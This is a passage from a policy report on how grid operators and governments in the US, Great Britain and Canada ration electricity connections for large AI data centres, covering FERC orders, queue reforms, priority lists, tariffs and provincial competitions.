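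- With firm contract demand, the data centre reserves a fixed amount, say 100 MW, and agrees not to take more. If the plant fails, it has to cut its consumption to 100 MW, but the operator need not plan for the other 400.
- With non-firm contract demand, the data centre also agrees a limit, but the operator can interrupt the supply when the network is short of capacity.

According to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*, a large data centre taking full service under the old rules would probably have had to wait for every upgrade. In June 2026, FERC settled some of the rates and terms for the new services and told PJM to revise other parts of its plan. Willkie Farr & Gallagher (2026) summarises FERC's view that PJM could not manage the expected growth through ad hoc deals and individual line owners' inconsistent practices.

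On 14 January 2026 FERC approved a process for "high impact large loads" from the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid across much of the Great Plains. These are customers of at least 50 MW on lines above 69 kilovolts (kV), or at least 10 MW on lower-voltage lines. They must go through additional studies and, once connected, send SPP live data and let it disconnect them remotely. They may not normally change their consumption by more than 20 MW a minute, so a 1 GW campus would take at least 50 minutes to go from idle to full power. SPP also created a fast track for power plants that serve only one of these customers and are no more than two substations away.

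FERC expected SPP's deposits to discourage speculative applications. An applicant pays a $10,000 fee and deposits $100,000, or $300,000 if the project needs a more detailed electrical study. These sums look too small to have much effect, because the developer in the earlier example, with its 30% chance at each site, would still gain from filing at eleven sites even if it lost the full $310,000 on each.

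On 5 June FERC approved a non-firm service for the same class of customer. Under it, SPP delivers power when the network has room and interrupts the supply when it doesn't. A customer can use the service for at most seven years, which gives it a reason to arrange firm service in the meantime. An AI company may prefer seven years of interruptible power to waiting that long for a firm connection.

### The June 2026 orders

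On 18 June FERC ordered each of the six regional operators, along with the line owners, to defend its tariff within 60 days or explain how to fix it. It raised Wright's 20 MW threshold to 50 MW, or about 20,000 Blackwell GPUs, and counted only customers on lines above 69 kV. The orders differ by region, but they cover five main issues:

- Applications and studies. FERC wants operators or line owners to study a large customer's request within 60 to 90 days. It also favours readiness tests and rising financial commitments to deter speculation.
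- The cost of upgrades. Operators would publish these costs, and whoever requests service for a data centre would sign an agreement to pay a minimum amount even if the data centre used less power than planned or never opened.
- Data centres beside power plants. Operators other than PJM, which already had its own case, need clear rules on when such a site uses the grid and what it pays.
- Flexible customers. FERC wants transmission services for those willing to limit their use of the grid, including interim service during upgrades.
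- Power plants built for a nearby data centre. Operators should consider studying the two together, and letting the plant supply up to the data centre's forecast demand before it completes the ordinary connection process.

FERC also gave each operator 30 days to report how it would secure enough generation for new large customers.

The operators started from very different positions. SPP already had much of what FERC wanted. MISO covers much of the Midwest and part of the South. Data centre capacity there had grown by 43% a year since 2020, but MISO's tariff had no consistent method for assessing large customers. There had been few large proposals in New England.

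FERC issued separate orders to grid operators, though many in the industry had expected a single national rule. Wilson and Li think separate orders are easier to defend against state challenges because they go only to operators that FERC already regulates. Wilson and Li expect the orders to shorten waits eventually but to bring developers little immediate benefit. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, report that FERC stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted but put the operators on a "short leash". Howland (2026), in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*, reports that Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to act. FERC has kept Wright's original proposal open and could still use it to write rules for regions without an operator.

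FERC told the operators to protect existing agreements and give developers time to finish those that were nearly complete. Companies that signed early may therefore avoid the new requirements, as AEP Ohio's older customers have so far.

The 60 days ended on 17 August, but operators could ask FERC to pause the proceedings for up to 90 more while they prepared their own proposals. Major operators filed on 16 November, the first working day after the longest possible pause, so most of them probably used it. PJM proposed to study large customers and power plants together in a one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). A year is much longer than the 60 to 90 days FERC had in mind, although PJM's review would also cover generation. Other operators focused on flexible demand, customers who bring their own generating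 capacity, and making costs more transparent. The June orders give interested parties 30 days to comment on the operators' responses, so FERC is unlikely to rule before mid-December.

### FERC's rejection of PJM's curtailment plan

FERC has already ruled on a more forceful plan from PJM. PJM forecasts that peak demand will grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 GW of the growth, and power plants may not keep up. It therefore proposed that new large customers should either bring matching new generation or accept power cuts when the region runs short.

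On 9 October 2026 FERC rejected nearly all of PJM's plan for connecting large loads. It kept only a definition of large loads and a registry of them, according to the legal blog Troutman Energy Report. The commissioners' main reason was that the Federal Power Act, in their words, "leaves to the states alone 'any other sale'" of electricity, most notably retail sales (The Hill, extracted in SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*, 2026). *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that they also thought the plan might discriminate unlawfully between customers.

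Four months earlier, FERC had approved SPP's interruptible service, which also lets a grid operator cut a data centre's power. But SPP's customers request that service, while PJM would have imposed curtailment on any new large customer that didn't bring generation. FERC seems more comfortable with an operator offering faster, less reliable transmission than with one deciding which retail customers lose power in a shortage. The distinction isn't obvious, because SPP's customers may be waiting for generation as well as transmission capacity.

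PJM's independent market monitor wanted PJM to go further and hold new large customers in a queue until the region had enough generation and transmission to serve them. The monitor filed a complaint asking FERC to establish PJM's authority to turn such customers away, but FERC denied the complaint, RTO Insider reports. PJM must keep the regional grid reliable, but it has no confirmed right to refuse a data centre that a local utility has agreed to serve. If the region runs short of electricity, it is largely up to 13 states to decide whose power to cut.

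### Who pays for grid upgrades

A developer generally pays for the line and substation that serve its own site. The cost of upgrades deeper in the network can go into transmission rates, which other customers pay too. Buckeye, an Ohio electricity cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of new demand in Dominion's service area around Virginia, most of it from data centres, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that consumer advocates from five states complained that FERC's June order to PJM didn't settle how to divide such costs.

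The Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November, and the president signed it on 3 December, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). The Act mainly overhauls federal permitting, but it also directs federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. States can use the revenue to reduce other customers' rates, and utilities must report their electricity sales to data centres separately. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) takes this description from a fact sheet by Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat and one of the bill's four sponsors.

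Heinrich's office, citing the power consultancy Grid Strategies, says data centres could contribute about $55 billion towards transmission costs over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under current policy. The estimate depends on how many data centres companies build, and Heinrich, as a sponsor of the bill, has an interest in a high figure.

Even $35 billion is small next to what the industry spends. PJM expects data centres to add 30 GW by 2030, which would cost $900 billion at Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt. The extra charge for the whole country over a decade would be less than 4% of that. Buckeye's figures work out at $1.2 billion of transmission per gigawatt, which is also 4% of the cost of the data centres themselves. Charges on this scale could noticeably affect other customers' bills, but they probably won't stop many AI projects.

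The rest of the Act may help developers more than the charges hurt them. EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Into Law* (2026) reports that it expands federal authority over interstate transmission, and supporters expect new lines to be built sooner. In central Ohio, where some applicants must wait until late 2031 for one line, connecting a year sooner could be worth far more than the upgrade charges.

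Supporters present the Act as a way to lower bills and build more. Todd Snitchler, who heads a trade association of competitive power suppliers, said it would help build transmission lines, pipelines and power plants without weakening environmental protections. The Sierra Club and the National Wildlife Federation object to the Act's limits on judicial review and its changes to the law that requires environmental assessments. Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, voted against the bill because she believes its changes to historic preservation law threaten tribal sovereignty.

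Allie Rosenbluth of the environmental group Oil Change International called the bill "a massive giveaway to the data center industry" and a backdoor for fossil fuels. The bill charges data centres more, but her worry is reasonable if easier permits for gas plants and pipelines save developers more than the new charges cost them. Most of the critics' objections concern permitting, not the principle that data centres should pay for upgrades.

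The effect on bills will depend on how regulators carry out the Act. A new transmission line often serves many customers, so regulators will have to decide how much of it a particular data centre "needed". They may also face the limit on federal authority that stopped PJM's plan in October. Congress can enlarge FERC's powers, but states set retail electricity prices and may resist a federal rule on what a data centre pays for its power.

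### The utility as gatekeeper

Federal rules can set a deadline for a study, but the company that owns the lines often carries it out. FERC said in June that it didn't want to change this arrangement in PJM. The owner's engineers judge which upgrades a new customer requires, and the owner generally profits from building them. Vistra, a power producer, complained to FERC that PJM's tariff doesn't explain how the operator and the line owners choose upgrades. Without a published method, an applicant will struggle to show that the company has asked for too much. FERC warned of disputes over slow studies, citing comments from Microsoft, among others, so even the largest customers depend on the utility's timetable.

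A utility can also stop accepting customers, as AEP Ohio did from 2023 until its regulator intervened. A developer can then complain to the state commission, wait, build its own power plant or move to another utility's area.

Complaints about grid connections are slow and hard to win. In April 2026 Oklo, a nuclear power company, applied to connect a 750 MW power plant to the grid run by PJM, a regional operator. PJM listed six deficiencies in May, which Oklo says it corrected in time, and five more possible ones in June, including a modelling report and checklist that Oklo had not resubmitted. In August PJM removed the project from that round of studies. Oklo complained to FERC, which ruled in September that the company had not shown that PJM broke its own tariff. A data centre developer who challenges a utility has the same basic problem, because the utility knows the network and wrote most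 of the procedure, and the project loses time while the case goes on.

Utilities use this position mainly to limit financial risk, as AEP Ohio's tariff does. They have little reason to care which AI models a customer trains, and a state that wanted to influence that would have to work through its utility commission or pass a law.

### Federal control or many local gatekeepers

Developers had hoped for a faster federal route but face a landscape "more fractured than ever", according to *Data centers aren't getting the federal fast lane they hoped for* (Allsup, 2026). Ben Schifman of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Spotlight PA (2026) that local zoning, state and municipal permits, grid connections and supply chains all tend to hold projects back more than federal permitting does.

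Events of the past year mostly support this view. FERC can set study deadlines, approve new kinds of service, change transmission charges and reject a regional operator's plan. It doesn't choose sites or set retail electricity prices, and its June orders give it no role in picking which applicant a utility connects first. After the October ruling, a data centre company with projects in several PJM states may face different curtailment rules in each state.

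But federal influence is growing. The new Act gives regulators a mandate on costs that they lacked before, and reliability rules offer another way to regulate data centres directly. On 21 October 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability standards under FERC's supervision, asked FERC to approve new registration categories for owners and operators of "computational loads". FERC had told it in July to address the risks these loads pose to the grid. Registration would make data centre companies directly responsible for meeting reliability standards, whatever their contracts with the local utility.

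Divided authority also limits what any one gatekeeper can demand. A state can refuse a data centre or attach expensive conditions, but the developer may take the project to another state, so the state has the most leverage when the site offers something hard to find elsewhere, such as spare transmission capacity. A federal refusal would be much harder to escape without leaving the country, but FERC has no general power to refuse a data centre a connection. The Federal Power Act also forbids undue discrimination in the transmission service FERC regulates, so it would be difficult to defend favouring one AI company over another or making a connection depend on how the customer uses its chips.

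## Connections ranked by public priority: Great Britain and continental Europe

British ministers have taken powers to favour some grid customers over others, which American law makes it difficult for a grid operator to do. They plan to publish a list of strategically important projects, including AI data centres, and to have network companies offer those projects scarce capacity first.

Applications to connect to Great Britain's high-voltage transmission network go to the National Energy System Operator (NESO), a public body. Separate companies own the transmission lines, and regional companies run the lower-voltage distribution networks. The energy regulator, Ofgem, oversees them all.

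### How the queue tripled

According to Ofgem's consultation document *Curate* (2026), the new demand that network companies had contracted to connect rose from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. Peak demand on the whole British system last winter was 45 GW. Greenberg Traurig's *The new race for power* dates this peak to 11 February 2026.

Ministers often say that the queue grew by 460% in six months, which looks inconsistent with a rise from 41 to 125 GW. The higher figure covers only the transmission network, as the UK government's *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* (2026) makes clear. Ofgem's breakdown gives nearly the same result:

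| Network | November 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission | 17 GW | 97 GW | about 470% |
| Distribution | 24 GW | 29 GW | about 20% |
| Both | 41 GW | 125 GW | about 205% |

(The last column uses Ofgem's rounded figures, which is also why the June total is 1 GW less than its parts. The government puts the transmission queue at 96 GW.)

Data centres account for most of the rise. Ofgem counted about 315 of them in the queue, totalling 73 GW, and the 206 projects above 100 MW held 93% of that capacity. Between May 2024 and August 2025, developers of at least 9 GW of battery projects in the transmission queue changed their requests to data centres.

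Many applicants don't intend to run a data centre. Ofgem describes "powered land" developers, who assemble a site, planning permission and a grid connection, then sell the package to someone else. A developer of this kind may need to sell only one of its sites to make a good return on all of them. Ofgem estimates that building everything in the queue would cost £693 billion, about 23% of the UK's annual GDP.

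However, removing the speculators wouldn't end the shortage. When NESO surveyed the queue, 71 data centres totalling about 20 GW reported a financial commitment and a final decision to invest. The survey was voluntary and developers had an interest in looking serious, but even half of that demand would be large for a system that peaks at 45 GW. The latest count, an Ofgem analysis from 7 December quoted in *Data centre electricity requests reach 150% of UK peak demand, regulator finds* (Campbell, 2026), identified 373 data centre projects totalling 75.8 GW, of which 8.2 GW is due to connect by 2030.

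### Clearing out weak projects

Britain had already stopped connecting power stations and batteries purely in queue order. Under a reform that NESO has been carrying out since 2025, these projects must be both ready to build and needed for the government's clean power plan, and NESO has lowered the priority of more than 300 GW of surplus projects. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, customers who draw power faced an easier test, because they had to show readiness, for example by holding rights to enough land, but the rules treated all of them as needed.

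Ofgem and the government are now closing that gap with a three-part reform. "Curate", led by Ofgem, removes projects that are unlikely to be built. "Plan", led by ministers, moves chosen projects forward. "Connect" aims to build connections faster, for instance by letting developers build and own their high-voltage lines or connecting them early if they accept curtailment.

Under Curate, a data centre above 40 MW would have to guarantee a commitment fee from when it accepts a firm connection offer until it connects. It would forfeit the fee if it withdrew, and could also lose money if it reduced its capacity or broke the rules. Ofgem proposes a fee of £237,500 to £712,500 per MW, which is 2.5 to 7.5% of its estimate of the average capital cost per MW of a data centre. For 100 MW, the fee would be about £24 million to £71 million.

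In *Ofgem details proposals to remove speculation from the demand connections queue*, the industry association techUK supports a financial test but calls this fee "extremely high" and worries that it will make Britain less attractive to investors. For an AI data centre, the fee is a smaller share of the total cost than the percentages above. Ofgem assumes a cost of £9.5 million per MW, less than half of Epoch AI's $30 million, so Ofgem's figure probably leaves out most of the chips. Using Epoch's figure, the fee is roughly 1 to 3% of the project's cost.

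Ofgem's fee should still be enough to discourage duplicate projects. In the earlier example of a developer with five possible sites, a forfeitable deposit of $120,000 per MW limited it to one, and the lowest British fee is more than twice that. But the developer would owe nothing until it accepted an offer, so it could still apply at all five sites, compare the dates it was offered and accept only the best. The fee may therefore reduce the number of contracts more than the number of studies.

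After accepting an offer, developers would also have to pass milestones by showing a credible customer or end user, orders for electrical equipment with long delivery times, and the financial and technical ability to finish the project. Those that failed could lose their place. HSF Kramer points out that a developer whose customer withdraws may have to find another quickly. Ofgem says there are many developers and comparatively few buyers of compute, so the customer requirement would strengthen the largest AI and cloud companies when they negotiate with site owners.

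Ofgem has also dropped planning permission as an additional condition, and it rejected a test of the developer's track record because that could keep newcomers out.

The new rules would apply to projects already in the queue. In Ohio, by contrast, customers who signed early have so far avoided the new tariff, and FERC has given instructions to protect existing agreements. CMS's *Spring 2026 update on further Demand Connection Reform for Data Centres* (2026) calls the retroactive effect "hugely significant" and says it may disappoint developers who had hoped the upheaval was over. Ofgem's consultation closed on 16 September, and the regulator planned to decide on the fee and milestones later in 2026.

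### Moving chosen projects forward

Until now, NESO and the network companies have had no way to put a particular customer first because ministers consider it important. In March 2026 the government proposed three ways to do so:

- Reallocation. When a project leaves the queue, its capacity goes to a strategic project instead of the next in line.
- Reservation. NESO holds future capacity, including a physical connection point at a substation, for a strategic project that isn't ready to apply.
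- Priority in batches. When NESO next studies a group of applications together, it places strategic projects ahead of the others.

The legal basis is the Planning and Infrastructure Act, which became law in December 2025. Section 14 lets ministers or Ofgem rewrite the licences and industry codes that govern connections. Section 17 lets them order network companies to change agreements that customers have already signed. They may use either power only to improve the connections process, but the Act expressly allows changes to the order in which projects connect. CMS reports that these two powers last until December 2028. Section 18, which is permanent, lets ministers designate strategic plans that NESO and the network companies must take into account when managing connections.

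The government's draft rules go further than a duty to take a plan into account. NESO already gives priority to some projects it designates itself, such as those critical to security of supply. Under the draft, it would treat any project on the government's list as if it had designated it, without an application from the developer or its own assessment of whether the project deserved that status. Burges Salmon, another law firm, stresses that central government, not the regulator, decides who qualifies.

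The Connections Accelerator Service is the best guide to how ministers might choose. This government team has helped selected projects find faster connections since December 2025. A government department or a regional mayor's authority has to sponsor each project. Officials then score it from 1 to 4 on each criterion. The economic criteria are capital investment, long-term jobs, and whether the project belongs to a sector favoured by the government's industrial strategy. The social criteria are the project's fit with government missions other than growth, and the size of its effect. Officials can add a "boost" for national security or exceptional public interest. They put the projects that pass on regional lists and choose a small number that the local network could realistically serve.

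### The bargain offered since October

On 28 October, alongside the Budget, the government set out what it wants in return. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) contains five tests that all data centres are "encouraged" to meet and that strategic ones must meet to receive extra help.

Data centres should cover the energy costs they create and agree a plan with local people for substantial investment in the area. New buildings should have a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or better, meaning the whole site uses no more than 1.3 times the energy that reaches the computing equipment. Data centres should also create local jobs and apprenticeships, favour British suppliers and help develop British AI hardware. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026), the security test includes giving the health service and other public bodies reliable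 access to compute.

Epoch AI assumes that the largest cloud companies' data centres use only 1.2 times as much electricity as their computing equipment alone, so many of their designs would probably pass the efficiency test unchanged. The hardware and public compute tests are more unusual, because they concern the chips inside the building and who gets to use them.

In exchange, a control centre chaired by the AI minister would reserve and reallocate connections for strategic sites and look for places with capacity available before 2030. It would also help strategic data centres take over other data centres' contracts to connect before 2030. If the holders can charge for those contracts, these takeovers will reward some of the speculators Ofgem's fee is meant to drive out. As a last resort, "exceptionally strategic" projects could temporarily generate their own power.

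The urgency comes from HM Treasury's estimate that Britain needs 6 GW of AI data centre capacity by 2030. The 8.2 GW of new capacity due to connect by then includes sites for ordinary cloud services and others that will open late or never. Unless existing sites provide much of the 6 GW, nearly three-quarters of the new capacity would have to serve AI and arrive on time.

The government has not yet defined "strategic", however, and Bot Mutiny found no penalty in the Covenant for missing a test. The title of Alexander (2026), *'Completely lacking in teeth'*, quotes Kat Jones, who campaigns against data centres in rural Scotland. Her description is fair for ordinary data centres. For strategic ones, the government can withhold a faster connection until the developer agrees to its terms, but it will need contracts or planning conditions to enforce promises after the power is on.

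### AI Growth Zones

The UK government has designated five AI Growth Zones for large AI data centres, spread across England, Scotland and Wales. CMS understands that data centre projects in these zones will always count as strategic demand, so a developer there can expect priority for reserved and reallocated capacity without competing for that status. The government's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* promises that its whole package of measures will bring power up to five years sooner and save a 500 MW data centre up to £80 million a year on electricity.

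The savings come from exempting data centres from part of the cost of running the electricity system. Drax's *Data centres to receive energy bill support from 2027* gives maximum discounts of £16 per megawatt-hour in Cumbria and £14 in the North East of England. A 500 MW site running at full power uses 4.38 million megawatt-hours a year, so the discounts would save it up to £70 million a year in Cumbria and £61 million in the North East. The government says other customers won't pay for the discounts, because data centres in well-chosen places lower the cost of the system. In Scotland, for example, they could use wind power that the network can't carry south and that the operator would otherwise pay wind farms not to generate.

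By Epoch AI's estimate, even £80 million a year is less than 1% of the cost of building and equipping a 500 MW AI data centre. The earlier connection is almost certainly the more valuable part of the offer, since the developer would otherwise pay for a site that earns nothing until it is connected. The government reports waits of up to 15 years.

On planning, CMS's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* lists the use of existing powers to protect land in the zones from conflicting development, and £4.5 million for a national expert team to help local authorities with applications. The government also proposes to require councils to consult the minister before approving certain developments, which would make it easier for the minister to take over those decisions.

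The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026) is open for comment until 8 January 2027. It would set national policy for large data centres in England that go through the planning system for major infrastructure, where ministers decide instead of councils. It doesn't cover the zones in Scotland and Wales. The draft includes a presumption in favour of consent, one of the topics in the UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of the draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026), which began on 7 December.

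Ministers choose the zones from sites that applicants put forward, and the government says it has considered how the benefits are spread around the country. Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* criticises the lack of national public consultation. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026), written by a blogger who advised on that investigation, reports its finding that 79.3% of the organisations in ministers' meetings about data centres between July 2024 and June 2026 were businesses.

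The North East zone shows how little a designation may change at first. The government announced it in September 2025 and said it was set to attract up to £20 billion. Responding to a freedom of information request, officials said this was an estimate of the investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, and nobody had committed the money. Ten large data centres in the region had received planning permission six months before the announcement, and no more were planned. Choosing sites that are nearly ready is a sensible way to get results by 2030, but the government shouldn't credit the zone with projects that were already going ahead, unless they depend on its priority for power or cheaper electricity.

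### Sustainability, maturity and price

The other European schemes that BloombergNEF reviewed use different criteria: sustainability in Spain, mostly maturity and technical readiness in Germany, and price in EDF's tender for French sites.

Sustainability criteria favour developers that can secure clean power, even if their projects are years from construction. EDF's task is simpler than a network company's because it is offering sites to buyers and doesn't have to weigh a data centre against every factory or housing estate that needs power.

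Suppose two 100 MW data centres, Alder and Birch, both want the last 100 MW at a substation. Both are invented, and the table reduces each scheme to a single test or, for Britain, to the three economic criteria.

| Ranking rule | Alder | Birch | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue order | Applied in 2023 | Applied in 2025 | Alder |
| Maturity (Germany) | Has planning permission and has ordered transformers | Still waiting for permission | Alder |
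| Sustainability (Spain) | 40% of its power from new renewables | 90% | Birch |
| Price (EDF) | Bids £8 million | Bids £11 million | Birch |
| Economic score (Britain) | Investment 3, jobs 2, sector 4: total 9 | Investment 3, jobs 3, sector 4: total 10 | Birch |

If Alder's customer were the Ministry of Defence, officials could add a national security boost. A boost of two points would put Alder ahead, 11 to 10.

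Combining criteria doesn't remove the problem. Suppose officials give Alder 9 out of 10 for maturity and 4 for sustainability, and give Birch 5 and 9. With equal weights, Birch wins by 7 to 6.5. If maturity counts for 60%, Alder wins by 7 to 6.6. The result changes when the weight on maturity passes about 56%. Few people outside the industry would notice a change from 50 to 60%, but a developer could profitably spend a lot of money lobbying for it.

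Developers also change their projects to suit the rule. Alder would look for more renewable power under a sustainability ranking, and Birch would order its transformers sooner under a maturity ranking. An authority that announces its criteria early can thus influence companies' projects, including those that lose.

### The charge of picking winners

Critics of the British plan worry that officials will choose which businesses to favour, making homes and factories wait longer. CMS calls the priority for strategic demand "a fundamental shift in the use of the grid connection regime". It adds that choosing among customers is a much wider question than choosing among power stations, because the customers serve every part of the economy. An energy ministry can judge how much wind power the country needs, but it has no special knowledge of whether a data centre is worth more than a steelworks.

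The government accepts part of this criticism in its assessment. It says that projects without priority may face costs from delay, which it has not quantified, and that capacity released from the queue would normally have gone to the next project in line.

Suppose a speculative project gives up 200 MW. Next in the queue are a housing development that needs 30 MW and a factory that needs 70 MW. Further back is a 200 MW data centre on the government's list. In queue order, the homes and the factory would connect and leave 100 MW for others, but under the new rules the data centre would take all 200 MW.

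The government replies that important projects are already stuck behind applicants who will never build, and that this harms housing and industry as well. It intends to prioritise only a limited number of projects and to keep the process open to all other viable applicants. Besides data centres, the list could include charging hubs for electric vehicles and factories switching to electricity, and the accelerator service already helps hospitals and prisons.

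The homes and the factory are clearly worse off under the priority list than under a reform that removed weak projects and then followed the queue. They may be no worse off than with no reform, since the speculative project might then keep its 200 MW and they would wait anyway. Ministers tend to compare the list with no reform, but the other comparison is the fairer test, because Ofgem could introduce its fee and milestones without a priority list.

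The case for a list is strongest when a project has large public benefits that its developer can't capture, or must open by a certain date to be useful. Some AI data centres may qualify, for example if the health service would otherwise depend on computers abroad. The case is weaker for letting a data centre that mostly serves commercial customers connect ahead of a factory merely because it costs more to build. Yet capital investment is one of the economic criteria, and data centres are exceptionally expensive.

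The projects on a priority list also depend on who can nominate them. Regen's *Demand connections reform* (2026) supports prioritisation, but objects that places outside the areas run by regional mayors can't put projects forward. A housing development there would need a national department to sponsor it. Regen also wants the government to publish more data on the queue, broken down by sector, size, place and expected connection date. Without it, outsiders can't work out which homes or factories a strategic project has overtaken.

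As a safeguard, the draft rules would require ministers to publish the projects they choose and explain why each fits a designated plan. A rejected developer could then see which projects ministers preferred, but not necessarily how officials scored its own.

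## Electricity supply as a separate permission

In Britain, a data centre with a grid connection can buy electricity from any supplier willing to sell to it. Quebec and British Columbia each have a publicly owned utility that supplies almost the whole province, mainly from hydroelectric dams. A monopoly utility normally has a duty to serve anyone who pays the standard rate. Both provinces have removed that duty for large data centres, so a developer there needs permission to become a customer.

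### Quebec: the minister's approval and a doubled rate

Projects of 5 MW or more in Quebec have needed authorisation from the minister responsible for energy since 2023, according to the law firm BLG (2026). That threshold is low for AI, since 5 MW powers only about 2,000 Blackwell GPUs. The minister weighs the utility's technical capacity against a project's economic, social and environmental effects. In November 2023 the government divided 956 MW among 11 projects, mostly in batteries, hydrogen and other heavy industry. Bill 69, a June 2025 law, strengthened the minister's role.

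In February 2026 Quebec's state-owned utility, Hydro-Québec, proposed charging data centres above 5 MW an average of 13 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour, about double what large customers pay now. New data centres would pay this rate from the start, while existing ones would have five years to adjust. Paying it wouldn't exempt a data centre from the selection process. Decoder.ca's *Hydro-Québec Targets Data Centre Power Rates* (2026) reports that the utility expects data centre demand to grow sevenfold by 2035, to more than 1,000 MW.

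The rate needs approval from the provincial energy regulator, the Régie de l'énergie. In evidence filed in July, Google (2026) asked the Régie to reject the rate, arguing that Hydro-Québec shouldn't base data centres' rates on the full cost of new generation. Power Advisory (2026), a consultancy working for a group of cryptocurrency and data centre companies, told the Régie that the proposal departs from the province's usual way of dividing costs between customers.

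Quebec's old dams produce cheap electricity and new power stations cost more, so any growth in demand raises the average cost. A new steelworks raises it as much as a new data centre that uses the same amount of electricity, but only the data centre would pay the full cost of the extra supply. Cost alone therefore doesn't justify the difference, though Quebec can still defend it as a policy choice about which industries deserve cheap power.

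A 100 MW data centre running all year would pay about C$114 million at the new rate, roughly C$57 million more than at the old one. The annual increase is less than 2% of the roughly US$3 billion it costs to build and equip an AI data centre of that size. It would hurt a cloud company with older, cheaper machines much more, and it probably matters less to a large AI developer than whether the minister grants permission.

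### British Columbia: 400 MW by competition

British Columbia decides in advance how much power data centres can have. On 30 January, the province opened a competition for up to 400 MW over two years (Government of British Columbia, 2026). The provincial utility, BC Hydro (2026), reserves 300 MW of this for AI data centres and 100 MW for conventional ones, and any unused part of the 100 MW goes to AI. The 300 MW for AI would power about 120,000 Blackwell GPUs, a quarter of the capacity of the Abilene campus.

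The competition applies to projects of 10 MW or more, according to the Government of British Columbia's *Industrial Electricity Allocation Framework*. Mining, forestry, manufacturing and liquefied natural gas (LNG) don't have to compete. Data centres that had already signed an agreement for a detailed connection study, or paid a design deposit on the local network, stay in the old process. The province has permanently banned new connections for cryptocurrency miners, so they can't apply, according to Barchart's *B.C. says AI and data centre projects must compete for power*.

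To pass the first stage, applicants must offer to pay at least 10% above the standard tariff, show that they can finance the project, and agree to cut their demand by at least 10% on a day's notice, without compensation, for at least 144 hours a year. A 100 MW data centre that cut 10 MW for 144 hours would lose less than 0.2% of its annual electricity, but the cuts can be valuable to BC Hydro because it can call for them when the system is under most strain.

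BC Hydro then scores the applications:

| Criterion | Weight | Examples of what counts |
|---|---|---|
| Costs and benefits to BC Hydro | 30% | Revenue, cost of service, willingness to cut demand |
| Data sovereignty | 30% | Where the company is incorporated, foreign control and access, share of the site set aside for sovereign use |
| Community and provincial economy | 20% | Jobs, training, location in a region that has lost industry |
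| Environment | 10% | Efficient use of power and water, readiness to reuse heat |
| First Nations | 10% | Equity, jobs, contracts, letters of support |

The sovereignty criterion lets the province influence who owns the compute and who uses it. If a Canadian company scores 9 out of 10 on sovereignty and an American one scores 3, the Canadian company leads by 1.8 points in the weighted total. The American company can make up the difference by scoring six points higher than its rival on costs and benefits, perhaps with a larger premium and deeper cuts, or nine points higher on the provincial economy.

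The competition therefore combines a ranking with a partial auction. After receiving a feasibility study, a developer can revise its price and the cuts it offers before the final scoring. It must also post security of C$25,000 per MW, or C$2.5 million for a 100 MW project, according to BC Hydro's (2026) briefing for applicants. BC Hydro returns the security to losing bidders, but winners forfeit it if they pull out or if BC Hydro has not begun supplying them by the end of 2034. The security is a weak safeguard against idle claims, because a winner could hold an unused allocation for eight years before forfeiting it.

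BC Hydro was due to notify applicants in mid-September 2026, according to its *Emerging industries connections*. The rules allow it to publish the winners' names but don't require it to. Winners get a place in the ordinary connection queue, or keep the one they have, but aren't guaranteed electricity by any particular date. Losing applicants can't enter that queue, and BC Hydro removes those already in it. In answers to applicants' questions, BC Hydro said it expected to hold the next competition in early 2028.

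The utility has unusually wide discretion. It may reduce the amount of power on offer at any time, and its terms impose "no requirement to act reasonably or provide reasons" for most decisions. Applicants waive the right to sue, and if a court set the waiver aside, they could recover only their application costs. An independent observer monitors the process, but a rejected developer has much less recourse than one who loses a planning case, even though the province is formally just choosing its customers.

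The opposition Conservatives accuse the government of picking "winners and losers", according to TheEnergyMag's *British Columbia Opens 400MW Power Competition for AI Data Center Projects* (2026). The Conservative Party of BC argues in *NDP rations electricity for new industries while letting B.C.'s core industries decline* that rationing by officials raises costs and discourages investment, and that the province should build more supply. The government replied that power used by an industry with few jobs isn't available to industries that would create more, according to records of the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia.

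That argument supports some limit on data centres, but it doesn't obviously support the exemptions. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *BC Hydro's draft integrated resources plan and the future of energy policy* calculates that 400 MW would use about 5% of the province's current supply. The government has promised 600 MW to a single LNG project, Ksi Lisims, whose owners had not yet made a final decision to invest. Data centres compete with one another on published criteria, but only after ministers have decided how much power each industry gets.

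### Alberta: a temporary limit

Alberta has no provincial power company. Private generators sell into a competitive market, and a data centre pays the market price plus network charges. But in June 2025 the Alberta Electric System Operator (AESO), which runs the grid, limited new connections for customers of 75 MW or more to a total of 1,200 MW until 2028. Developers had asked for over 16,000 MW, but the AESO doubted that the system could reliably supply more than the limit.

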